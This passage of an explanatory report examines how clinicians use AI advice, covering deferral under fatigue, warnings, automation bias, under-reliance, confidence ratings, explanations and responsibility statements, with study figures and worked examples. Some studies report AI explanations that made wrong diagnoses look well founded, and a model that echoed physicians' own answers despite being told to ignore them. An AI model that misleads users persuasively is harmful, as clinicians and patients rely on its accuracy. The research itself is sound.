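In the invented example above, the model makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases. Suppose a clinician who read all 1,000 would make 80 errors. With the cutoff at 80%, the model keeps 800 cases and makes 40 errors on them, and the clinician reads the other 200.

| Arrangement | Model's errors | Clinician's errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 100 | 0 | 100 |
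| Clinician alone | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Deferral, clinician has enough time | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Deferral, clinician is rushed | 40 | 50 | 90 |

The clinician errs on 15% of the deferred cases even with enough time, compared with 8% overall, because cases that confuse the model tend to be hard for people too. Deferral still reduces total errors to 70, compared with 80 if the clinician reads everything. If haste raises the clinician's errors on deferred cases from 30 to 50, the total rises to 90, which is worse than having the clinician read everything. The two approaches break even when the clinician makes 40 errors on deferred cases, or one in five.

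Such a rise is plausible. Mou and colleagues cite a mammography study of 197 radiologists in which specificity was 82.7% early in the morning and 71.7% late in the morning. The share of healthy cases they wrongly called abnormal was therefore about 1.6 times as high later on, and the same proportional increase would turn 30 errors into 49. This comparison is rough because the study took place in a workshop and specificity covers only false alarms. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* that most deferral methods assume a person's accuracy never changes. Both teams propose software that allows for tiredness, but have tested it only on simulated people.

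The right comparison also depends on staffing. If a hospital has enough clinicians to read all 1,000 cases, even rushed deferral cuts their reading by four-fifths but leads to 10 more errors than having them read every case. If it doesn't, the alternative may be to use the model alone, and rushed deferral then prevents 10 errors. Before launch, a site can have clinicians read a set of deferred cases at the pace it expects and count their errors.

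### How people respond when software withholds an answer

Simulations like CoDoC's assume that people decide a deferred case as they would without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 US clinicians. Each clinician read nine descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and chose treatments for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. They had no AI for the first three cases. For the other six, some clinicians saw every prediction, while others saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions and a few correct ones.

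For conditions where the model was likely to mislead them, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% with its predictions. Withholding the predictions recovered part of the lost accuracy. But when clinicians knew that the model had withheld a prediction, they more often failed to treat patients who needed treatment than they did without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. They may have taken the missing prediction as a hint that the condition was absent, although the study does not establish why. The researchers used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, which no real system could do.

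Bondi and colleagues found a more favourable result when they asked people whether camera-trap photographs showed an animal. People were more accurate when the display reported that the AI system had deferred but hid its prediction. However, the researchers had chosen photographs on which the system was right only half the time, so its prediction could hardly have helped. A hospital should hide an uncertain output if it is little better than a guess, but has less reason to if it is still usually right.

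### How people respond to warnings about unfamiliar inputs

The evidence on warnings is thin. In *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare*, Radensky, Burson and colleagues (2022) showed mock-ups of pneumonia software to four radiologists and four other physicians. One alert, illustrated with X-rays that appeared to show children, warned that an X-ray differed from the training data. All four non-radiologists wanted this alert, but only one radiologist did. Four participants disregarded the AI suggestion when they saw the alert. Others found the alert irritating or had to read it several times.

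Two of six participants said they did not want a suggestion at all when the system was less reliable, while the other four wanted one in at least some situations. In a follow-up with 33 radiologists, alerts about very high or low confidence did not measurably improve accuracy. The follow-up did not test the alert for unfamiliar inputs, so the evidence on that alert comes from eight people's reactions to a mock-up.

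Radensky and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which Suresh and colleagues gave participants information about a model's training data. When the image was abnormal, the participants followed wrong recommendations less often, but their accuracy did not improve.

Harris, Capiola and colleagues, in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* (2025), had 130 people recruited online correct a program that labelled pictures of cats and dogs. Yellow borders marked the program's errors as low-confidence answers. One group saw errors on cats and dogs, and the other saw errors on animals outside the training categories, such as squirrels. The second group felt they understood the program better, but they were no more willing to rely on it and corrected fewer errors. Both groups saw the borders, so the experiment can't show whether marking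 low-confidence answers helps. Neither it nor the physician studies included dispatchers or infection-control nurses.

### Alarm fatigue and false reassurance

People who receive many false warnings may start to dismiss all warnings, a problem known as alarm fatigue. At three minutes per flag, the 2,075 flags from the sensitive detector setting in the earlier example would take staff about 104 hours, and the 258 from the strict one about 13. If tired staff properly examine only half of the 2,075 flags, they will find about 48 of the 95 unfamiliar inputs among them. If they properly examine 90% of the 258, they will find 54 of the 60, so the sensitive setting is worse in practice.

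A site can watch for alarm fatigue by counting how many flags staff close within a few seconds. It can also combine flags that have the same cause. For example, if a dirty lens affects 300 images, one request to clean the camera can replace 300 warnings to the dispatcher.

Flags can also make unflagged outputs look safer than they are. In the deferral example, 40 of the 70 errors are among the 800 cases the model did not defer. The error rate in those cases is 5%, half the original rate, but a clinician who assumes that someone has checked them will not look for the errors. Participants in the prescribing study described earlier seem to have made this mistake. Displays should therefore not put a green tick beside every unflagged output. A random check of 40 of the 800 cases would include about two errors on average, so the site would need to combine several months of checks to estimate the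 error rate.

### What a flag should tell the operator

A flag should give the reason for the warning, its consequence for the output, and the next step. A site can adapt this template:

> **Reason:** This [scan, image or record] differs from the cases we tested because [difference].
> **Consequence:** The [label or score] may be wrong. *Or:* The system gave no answer, which does not rule out [disease, fire or infection].
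> **Next step:** [Person] should [action] by [time].

For the three professions, the flags might read:

| | Physician | Dispatcher | Infection-control nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | We have not tested this software with scans from this machine. | The image is blurred, probably by dirt on the lens. | This patient is a newborn, and we tested the system only on adults. |
| Consequence | The suggested diagnosis may be wrong, even at 94% confidence. | The system has given no answer. There may still be a fire. | The system has given no label. This does not mean "no infection". |
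| Next step | Read the scan yourself now. If unsure, call the on-call radiologist. | Turn camera 12 to the ridge now, then report the lens. | Read the full chart and apply the written criteria today. |

The second wording of the consequence is meant to prevent the undertreatment that Jabbour and colleagues observed. Some detectors produce only a distance or a score, so they can't give a specific reason for a flag. Their flags should state that the input is unlike the training data and that the cause is unknown.

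Short wording can still mislead. One physician in the study by Radensky and colleagues took an alert about an unusual explanation to mean that the system had reached a brilliant conclusion in an exceptional case. A site can catch such misunderstandings before launch by showing each flag to a few operators and asking what they would do next.

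## How far wrong AI advice changes physicians' decisions

Many wrong AI outputs reach physicians without any flag, and hospitals count on physicians to notice them. AHRQ warns that people do not always review AI output as effectively or consistently as this requires. Researchers have tested whether physicians notice the errors by giving them cases with known answers and AI advice that is sometimes wrong.

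### Wrong diagnoses from a language model

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They could choose to consult diagnostic suggestions from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual references.

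Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received the model's suggestions unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. Three assessors then scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. The reasoning score covered the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

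| | Unaltered suggestions | Errors in three of six cases | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The trial's main result is a 14-point drop in the reasoning score, an estimate that adjusts for other influences on the scores. The unadjusted difference between the two groups' averages is 11.6 points. An adjustment of two or three points is not surprising, because with 22 physicians per group, chance can easily make one group stronger than the other. The unadjusted difference is also well within the confidence interval of the adjusted one.

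Both figures understate the effect of wrong advice because they average over six cases, only three of which included it. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the second group chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with wrong advice (2 × 76.1 − 90.5), 29 points below the first group.

Some of those 29 points may reflect the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. Every physician in the trial had access to suggestions, so there was no comparison group without them. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, described earlier, included cases without AI, and clinicians did worse with misleading predictions than with none.

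Hudes's *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* describes the largest effect, which comes from a 2026 preprint that has not yet been peer-reviewed. The 225 physicians in the study made harmful choices in 49.4% of the decisions targeted by deliberately harmful advice, compared with 2.0% under sound advice. Only two of them detected the manipulation.

### Following a label that the outcomes contradict

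Physicians who use a system every day can also learn from what happens to their patients. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether such feedback would correct a mistaken belief in an AI system. They recruited 223 self-reported doctors through Prolific, an online survey platform. The doctors averaged 13 years of experience in the first experiment and 11 in the second.

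Each participant saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease. Labels, supposedly from an AI system, described half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. For each patient, the participant decided whether to treat them and immediately learned whether they had recovered.

The patients' labels had no bearing on how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

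| | Effective drug: "highly sensitive" | Effective drug: "less sensitive" | Useless drug: "highly sensitive" | Useless drug: "less sensitive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Average effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the average physician withheld an effective drug from about 13 of the 30 patients labelled less sensitive. At the programmed recovery rates, this would have led to six or seven fewer recoveries, compared with one or two fewer in the other group.

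The physicians' own choices helped to hide the error. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 48% of the others would recover, only because more of the first group received the drug. The label therefore looks correct unless the physician compares only treated patients with each other. Physicians had clearer evidence in the second experiment, where they left about 19 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated and about 13 of those would have recovered anyway. They still rated the drug as moderately effective.

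In the first experiment, physicians with a better opinion of AI, or of this system's reliability, did not follow its labels measurably more closely, although Vinas and colleagues had expected them to. A hospital therefore can't assume that sceptical physicians won't follow a wrong label.

The task was much simpler than medical practice. Physicians had no patient history to consult. Nobody told them whether the system had been tested, and they may reasonably have assumed that it had. The experiments had no group without labels, so they measure the difference between the two labels, not what physicians would have done on their own.

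### How far pathologists move towards a wrong estimate

When the answer is a number, a physician can also accept advice in part. Suppose a tissue sample contains 15% tumour cells. A pathologist estimates 20%, sees that the AI system estimates 40%, and settles on 30%, halfway towards the advice. Direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. Because her estimate has risen above that level, the sample may now be sent for sequencing, which can miss a mutation that is present because the sample has too few tumour cells.

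In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts, 25 of them pathologists, each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with help from a working AI system that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half of the images had a 10-second time limit.

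The system improved the experts' estimates on average. The typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. The experts' final estimates were, on average, about halfway between their first estimates and the system's.

The results at the 25% threshold were less favourable. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, experts crossed the threshold to the system's side. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Estimates can therefore improve on average even as wrong decisions increase at the threshold that matters for treatment.

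Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of 7%, and note that earlier medical studies found 6% to 11%. The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the system was right or the expert had started out wrong, so the share of wrong advice that experts accepted when they had first been right must be higher. Some of the 38 changes may also be unrelated to the system, because people often give different estimates when they see the same image again. No group repeated the task without AI, so we can't tell how many changes would have happened anyway.

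These reversals were equally common with and without the time limit, with 19 in each condition. Experts relied on the system more under time pressure, moving 54% of the way towards its estimates instead of 48%. In the reversed cases, the average error was 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. The researchers conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but the difference in error could be due to chance because each condition had only 19 cases, which varied widely. A 10-second countdown also doesn't closely reproduce the pressure of working through a long day's list of specimens.

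### Whether experience protects against wrong advice

Experienced physicians may resist wrong advice better than novices. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment in which physicians' diagnostic accuracy held steady even when an AI system gave bad advice with a convincing rationale, while medical students deferred to it more.

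In the pathology experiment, more experienced experts relied less on the AI's advice. Rosbach and colleagues grouped the experts into four bands of experience and measured reliance from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it fully). Reliance fell by 0.06 with each band, so an expert with more than 15 years' experience would score about 0.18 lower than one with less than five. But only two participants had less than five years' experience, and because the measure combines right and wrong advice, it doesn't show whether experienced experts were better at choosing which advice to take.

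Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that people with high expertise are the most averse to algorithmic advice. But in experiments by Vinas and colleagues, the physicians who followed meaningless labels had more than a decade of experience on average, and they behaved much like the lay people in an earlier version of the study. The disease was invented, so they had no relevant knowledge of it. Experience probably protects physicians when they know enough to check the advice, but it may also lead them to reject advice that would have helped.

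### Whether a colleague's mistake would do the same harm

In a reply to Qazi and colleagues, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from a colleague also misleads physicians. They argue that the right response to AI advice depends on whether the physician or the AI system performs better on the task.

In their earlier study, Vinas and colleagues did not present the wrong labels as the work of an AI system, and lay participants followed them anyway. People may still give AI advice more weight than a person's. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and another study in which they moved about 45% of the way towards an algorithm's advice. These figures come from different people doing different tasks, so they can't show whether physicians would respond differently to the same wrong diagnosis from software than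 from a colleague.

Physicians who received altered suggestions got wrong advice in three of the six cases. This changes how to read the trial, because no sensible physician should defer to a system that is wrong so often. These physicians clearly did not accept every suggestion, since they got 76% of the diagnoses right. Accepting every suggestion would have given them 50%, if the other three suggestions were right.

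If a system gave wrong advice in one case out of ten and physicians reacted as they did in the trial, the share of correct first-choice diagnoses would fall by about 3 points instead of 14. The drop could be larger if physicians checked a mostly reliable system less carefully. The objection doesn't refute the finding that wrong advice causes errors, but it does mean that a hospital can't use the size of the drop in this trial to decide whether its physicians should accept more AI advice or less.

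### When a physician and an AI system do better together

Suppose a physician working alone is right in 80% of cases and an AI system in 90%, and that their errors are independent. These numbers are invented. In 1,000 cases, they would agree or differ as follows:

| | AI system right | AI system wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician right** | 720 | 80 |
| **Physician wrong** | 180 | 20 |

The system can correct the physician in 180 cases where she would be wrong and mislead her in 80 where she would be right. If she accepts 60% of the right corrections, she gains 108 correct decisions. If she also accepts 40% of the wrong ones, she keeps 48 of her 80 right answers. With the 720 cases that both get right, she makes 876 correct decisions, or 87.6%, compared with 80% for her alone and 90% for the system alone.

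To beat the system, she has to save more cases by rejecting its errors than she spoils by rejecting its corrections. With *H* as the rate at which she accepts right corrections and *F* as the rate for wrong ones, as before, this requires

$$80(1-F) > 180(1-H)$$

If the physician accepts 60% of the system's right corrections and 40% of its wrong ones, she avoids 48 of its errors but rejects 72 corrections that were right. Even if she rejected every wrong correction, she would have to accept more than 56% of the right ones to do better than the system. The next table applies several pairs of rates to the same 1,000 cases. The first pair comes from the averages that Berger and colleagues found across ten datasets.

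| Right corrections accepted | Wrong corrections accepted | Physician with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | 20% | 84.5% |
| 60% | 40% | 87.6% |
| 100% | 100% | 90.0% |
| 90% | 30% | 93.8% |

Only the last physician improves on the system's accuracy. Her advantage would be smaller if she and the system tended to make mistakes on the same cases. If both were wrong in 60 cases instead of 20, with each one's overall accuracy unchanged, her result would fall from 93.8% to 91.4%.

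Now suppose the physician is right 90% of the time and the system 80%. In 1,000 cases, the system can correct her in 80 and mislead her in 180. If she accepted 60% of the valid corrections and 40% of the misleading ones, she would gain 48 correct decisions and lose 72, so her accuracy would fall from 90% to 87.6%. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right that the same habits can help one physician and harm another.

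Real studies show a similar pattern. In the Hindustan Times article *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, Rajiva Gupta, a hospital physician in India, describes an analysis of 52 studies. Clinicians' performance rose by seven percentage points with AI help, yet more than half of the teams failed to beat the clinician or the AI, whichever was better alone. Both results can be true because a team can improve on its weaker member and still fall short of the stronger one, as the first two rows of the table show.

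The average gain is also uncertain in some specialties. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* combined 23 studies, in which AI help raised clinicians' sensitivity from 66% to 79% and specificity from 82% to 87%. But the overall difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, and the studies covered different cancers and AI systems.

According to Epocrates, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that pairing people with a model improved results when the people outperformed the model and worsened them when the model was better. The calculation using acceptance rates from Berger and colleagues suggests one reason. An 80% accurate physician paired with a 90% accurate system would be 5.5 points less accurate than the system alone. A physician who is more accurate than the system would lose less than one point, because keeping her own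 answer is usually right.

People might learn to use AI advice better with practice. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed 74 studies from a meta-analysis in which human-AI teams did not, on average, outperform the better of the human or the AI alone. It argues that this result reflects experimental designs that paid too little attention to human learning. That may be true, but the physicians in the study by Vinas and colleagues saw the outcome of all 60 of their decisions and still believed the labels. Feedback probably helps little unless it lets physicians compare cases where they followed the system with similar cases where they did not.

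### Correct advice that physicians reject

In the example with the stronger AI system, physicians make 18 more correct decisions per 1,000 if they accept right corrections 10 percentage points more often, but only 8 more if they accept wrong ones 10 points less often. Under-reliance can therefore cause more wrong decisions than automation bias when the system is better than the physician.

In a randomised trial with 50 physicians, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found signs that the physicians relied too little on the AI (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*). Access to the language model GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who used conventional resources, though with so few participants the true gap could be anywhere from 2 to 30 points.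 Epocrates gives median scores of 92% for GPT-4 alone and 76% for the physicians who could use it.

Physicians in this trial chose what to ask the model, so they may not have seen some answers that would have helped them. The gap is therefore an upper limit on what they lost by rejecting good advice. The pathology experiment gives more direct evidence because every expert saw the system's estimate. Rosbach and colleagues describe the experts as reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the system was right.

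Systems newer than GPT-4 also outperform physicians on some diagnostic tasks. Gupta cites a 2026 study in *Nature* of an autonomous system called MIRA, which correctly diagnosed 87.8% of 311 cases from simulated health records, compared with 78.1% for physicians. If a system had that advantage on a hospital's own patients, a physician who distrusted it by default would make more errors than one who tended to accept its diagnoses.

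Tallying correct decisions counts every error the same, so a physician also has to consider how much harm following or rejecting the advice could do, as with the action thresholds described earlier.

### What written cases leave out

Stanford Medicine (2026) reports that in several studies from 2025, language models matched or outperformed physicians on fixed clinical cases. In a fixed case, someone has already chosen and written down the relevant facts. A physician on a ward has to gather the facts herself, and can examine the patient again, order a test or ask a colleague, which gives her more chances to catch a wrong suggestion than the participants in most of these experiments had.

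Multitasking, the late hours of a shift and long runs of correct outputs also make errors harder to catch in real work. Researchers usually include many errors so that they have enough to study, which gives participants more reason for suspicion than a reliable system would. Qazi and colleagues wrote their errors deliberately, while Rosbach and colleagues used the natural mistakes of a working system. A hospital's software may make different kinds of mistakes, which could be easier or harder to spot than those in either study.

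Participants in an experiment also know that no patient will suffer if they are wrong. This could make them less careful than they would be at work, or more willing to overrule the system. An experiment that lasts an hour or two cannot show whether months of regular use will weaken the skills physicians need to catch errors.

A study can measure diagnosis accurately without measuring patients' health. Gupta cites a 2026 trial in Kenya in which AI improved diagnoses but did not significantly reduce treatment failure. A correctly diagnosed patient may be unable to afford the treatment or may have another illness that makes it unsafe.

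## Tested ways of presenting AI advice to physicians

A hospital can decide how an AI system's advice reaches physicians, even though it can't remove every error from the system. It can add a confidence rating or an explanation, show the advice before or after physicians form their own view, remind them who is responsible, and train them to judge the advice. Researchers have tested all these measures, mostly in short experiments with written cases or images.

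### Whether to show a confidence rating

In the trial described earlier, altered ChatGPT suggestions misled physicians who had taken a course on AI. The same team then tested a remedy. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which they could consult or ignore. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group of physicians saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two cues:

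- ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, meaning a standard set of test questions
- a rating of the recommendation for the case at hand, as a number and a traffic-light colour, which the researchers calculated as the mean from three language models of different families

Reviewers graded the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could range from slight to large.

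The trial can't show which cue helped, because everyone in that group saw both. The benchmark figure is the same for every case, so it can only make a physician more or less willing to accept recommendations in general. It may even have done harm, since a high benchmark score is a reason to accept advice and half of the advice in this trial was wrong. The traffic light changes from case to case, so it could help her tell good recommendations from bad. Two more groups, each shown a single cue, would have separated the effects. This matters to hospitals because a benchmark figure takes almost no work to display, while the traffic light requires three models to assess every case.

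The 7.6-point result also doesn't show what happens when the rating is wrong. A green light on a wrong recommendation discourages physicians from making a check that might have caught the error, and a red light on a right one encourages them to discard it. As an invented example, suppose a rating with only two colours gives a green light to 80% of right recommendations and 30% of wrong ones.

| Per 1,000 recommendations (invented numbers) | Half are wrong, as in the trial | One in ten is wrong |
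|---|---|---|
| Green light, recommendation right | 400 | 720 |
| Green light, recommendation wrong | 150 | 30 |
| Red light, recommendation right | 100 | 180 |
| Red light, recommendation wrong | 350 | 70 |
| Share of red lights on right recommendations | 22% | 72% |

If half of the recommendations are wrong, a physician who rejects those with a red light will usually be right. If only one in ten is wrong, most red lights appear on correct recommendations, so the physician should check those recommendations rather than reject them outright. Green lights are more reliable in this case, but 30 of the 100 wrong recommendations still get one.

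The rating may also be less accurate in practice than in the trial. Because the researchers planted the errors, the three rating models were not particularly likely to share them. When a language model makes its own mistake on a difficult case, other models may make the same mistake and rate it green.

Wang and colleagues, who developed the method described earlier for tracing uncertainty to particular inputs, ran a small study with five medical experts. The experts looked at nine images of blood cells, each with a model's label and an uncertainty score, and said how much they agreed with the label. Six labels were wrong, and three of those had low uncertainty scores, which made them look reliable. The experts agreed with the wrong labels in 12 of 30 answers (40%).

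Wang and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores alone don't prevent over-reliance. But nobody judged the labels without scores, so the scores may still have reduced over-reliance. The 40% figure also includes both wrong labels with a warning score and wrong labels with a reassuring one.

The experts then saw which parts of each image had made the model uncertain. This tended to raise their confidence in right labels and lower it in wrong labels with high uncertainty scores. For wrong labels with low scores, the effect was mixed. In four of these answers, the expert became more confident in the wrong label because, they explained, the model's uncertainty matched their own.

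More detailed ratings aren't necessarily better. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three ways of displaying a language model's uncertainty with 192 people, who were not a sample of physicians. Participants answered eight difficult medical questions with access to the model's answers, half of which were wrong, and saw one of the displays or none. Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the model more often. Scores for each step of the model's reasoning made them less likely to search the web or open the links provided. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. A hospital that adds such a display should monitor whether its physicians check the AI's answers less.

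### Whether to explain the advice

Explanations did not significantly improve clinicians' accuracy with a biased model in a study that *JAMA* published in December 2023. Jabbour and colleagues ran it before their work on withholding predictions, to test whether explanations are a better safeguard than scores because they let physicians judge the reasoning as well as the answer. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed the same three causes of respiratory failure. They were right 73% of the time without AI, 75.9% with a standard model's predictions and 77.4% when they also saw image-based explanations. A systematically biased model lowered their accuracy to 61.7%, or 63.9% with explanations. Two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that AI could be biased by patients' demographics.

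*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of presenting an AI system's diagnosis of a skin image. Participants saw the prediction and its confidence score either alone or with a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, similar images with the same label, or an explanation written by the language model GPT-4V.

In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training decided whether each of 12 images showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The system was right on 10 images and wrong on two. The table shows how much its advice changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

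| Display, lay participants | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations made lay people follow the system more, whether it was right or wrong. They had the best overall result only because the system was right so often. Assuming people kept following the system at the same rates, written explanations would lose their advantage over the prediction alone if the system were right less than about 58% of the time. One written explanation made a wrong label look well founded by describing an irregular but harmless mole as asymmetrical, which is a recognised sign of melanoma.

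The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians the much harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses for each image. Without AI, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, and AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. As noted earlier, wrong advice barely changed accuracy in this experiment. That held for every display, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians resisted the wrong advice.

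That conclusion should be treated with caution because the physicians could lose at most 11.5 points, while the lay participants had started at about 70%. The result also would not change if a physician replaced her own wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the system. The 320 medical students who did the same task relied on the system more, which is better evidence. Columbia DBMI says the persuasive effect fades sharply with clinical training, "though not completely". *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports both effects among physicians.

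Adding written explanations to the AI's prediction did not make physicians more accurate. The accuracy of their first choice rose by 17.7 points with the explanations and by 25.8 points with the prediction alone. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that clinicians performed best without an explanation, but the difference could be due to chance. Written explanations helped physicians' confidence match their accuracy more closely.

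The physicians also left much of the good advice unused. The system was right on about 79% of the images, but the physicians' first choice was right on only about a third. Their three answers included the right diagnosis about 60% of the time, so many physicians probably listed the system's suggestion without putting it first.

An explanation can help people reject an AI system's wrong answers if they can check it themselves. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. With a language model's explanations, they agreed with 89.2% of its right answers and recovered from 47.5% of its wrong ones. With its answers alone, the figures were 62.5% and 27.5%.

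The results probably differ from those for skin images because an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to test the explanation, whereas a lay person looking at a mole can't easily tell whether "asymmetrical" is a fair description. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations increased reliance on wrong answers, but that inconsistencies within the explanations could reduce that reliance. Hospitals should therefore prefer explanations that cite facts a physician can check in the chart or with the patient.

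### Whether the physician or the AI system goes first

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) asked 70 US physicians to diagnose up to six written cases in an hour with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the system's analysis before giving their own. The other group answered first, using conventional resources such as medical databases, then saw the analysis and could revise their answers. Both groups could also see a summary of where they and the system agreed and disagreed.

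| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 75% is the average for first answers from the same physicians who reached 82% after receiving a second opinion, so part of the rise may come from looking at the case again. Seeing the analysis raised their score for final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and lowered it in 8%.

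The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). For final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI analysis first scored 8.9 points higher. But the researchers did not plant errors, and the system alone scored higher than unaided physicians, so anything that made physicians follow it more was likely to raise their scores. The trial therefore can't show which order better protects physicians from wrong advice.

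Xu and colleagues also varied the order and found no difference in final accuracy. But when physicians saw the AI's answer and a written explanation first, the share classed as deferential rose by 19 percentage points. Physicians were classed as deferential if they were right only on images where the AI was right. This measure is crude because physicians who seldom recognise these diseases may fit the definition without following the AI.

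A physician who sees the AI's advice first may anchor on it, looking for signs that fit and giving less weight to the others. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to an initial diagnosis before they see the advice. The physician can write down her leading diagnosis, and perhaps a rough probability. She can then see where she and the system differ, and with a written record she can't persuade herself afterwards that she had suspected the system's diagnosis all along.

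Physicians take longer when they commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Among those who followed Everett and colleagues' instructions, a case took an average of 723 seconds when the physician answered first and 631 seconds when the AI did. A physician may also stick with a wrong first answer, as the pathologists in the earlier experiment seemed to do. When time is short and local tests show that the system is clearly better than the physicians at a task, it may be better for them to see its answer first.

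The system can also anchor on the physician's answers. Everett and colleagues examined 29 cases from each group. When physicians had given the system their answers along with the case, its analysis included all three of their diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% in the other group. Telling the system to disregard their answers did not always prevent this. A physician who wants a second opinion should therefore keep her view in her own notes and give the system only the facts of the case.

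### How to remind physicians of their responsibility

Hospitals often make physicians responsible for any decision they make with AI. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) tested whether this responsibility makes physicians more careful. They randomly assigned 105 licensed physicians to four groups and analysed the 96 who passed attention checks, 24 in each group. The physicians diagnosed 10 cases adapted from China's medical licensing examination, saw GPT-5.2's advice and reasoning, and could then change any answer that differed from the advice.

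Three groups also read a statement that divided responsibility between the physician and the AI system's developers, and saw a reminder before they gave their final answers.

| Responsibility | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No statement | 59.2% | 15 points |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 19 points |
| Shared equally | 49.6% | 38 points |
| "Dynamic": cues when physician and AI disagree | 71.7% | 4 points |

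Full responsibility made no measurable difference. Cues at the moment of disagreement raised accuracy by 12.5 points compared with no statement (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). The lower accuracy under equal responsibility could be due to chance, but the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy much less well.

Physicians changed their diagnoses more often when they shared responsibility equally and when they received cues at points of disagreement. But accuracy rose only with the cues, so a greater willingness to change answers can't explain the gain. The cues may have led physicians to check the case before changing their minds. Liu and Wu suggest that equal sharing makes people less vigilant, but they did not measure how responsible the physicians felt.

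The trial also can't show whether the cues worked because they mentioned responsibility or because they made physicians look at the case again. A neutral message, such as "You and the system disagree. Which finding supports each diagnosis?", might work just as well. The four-point gap between confidence and accuracy is surprisingly small, since over only ten cases luck alone would usually produce a wider gap, even for a well-calibrated physician.

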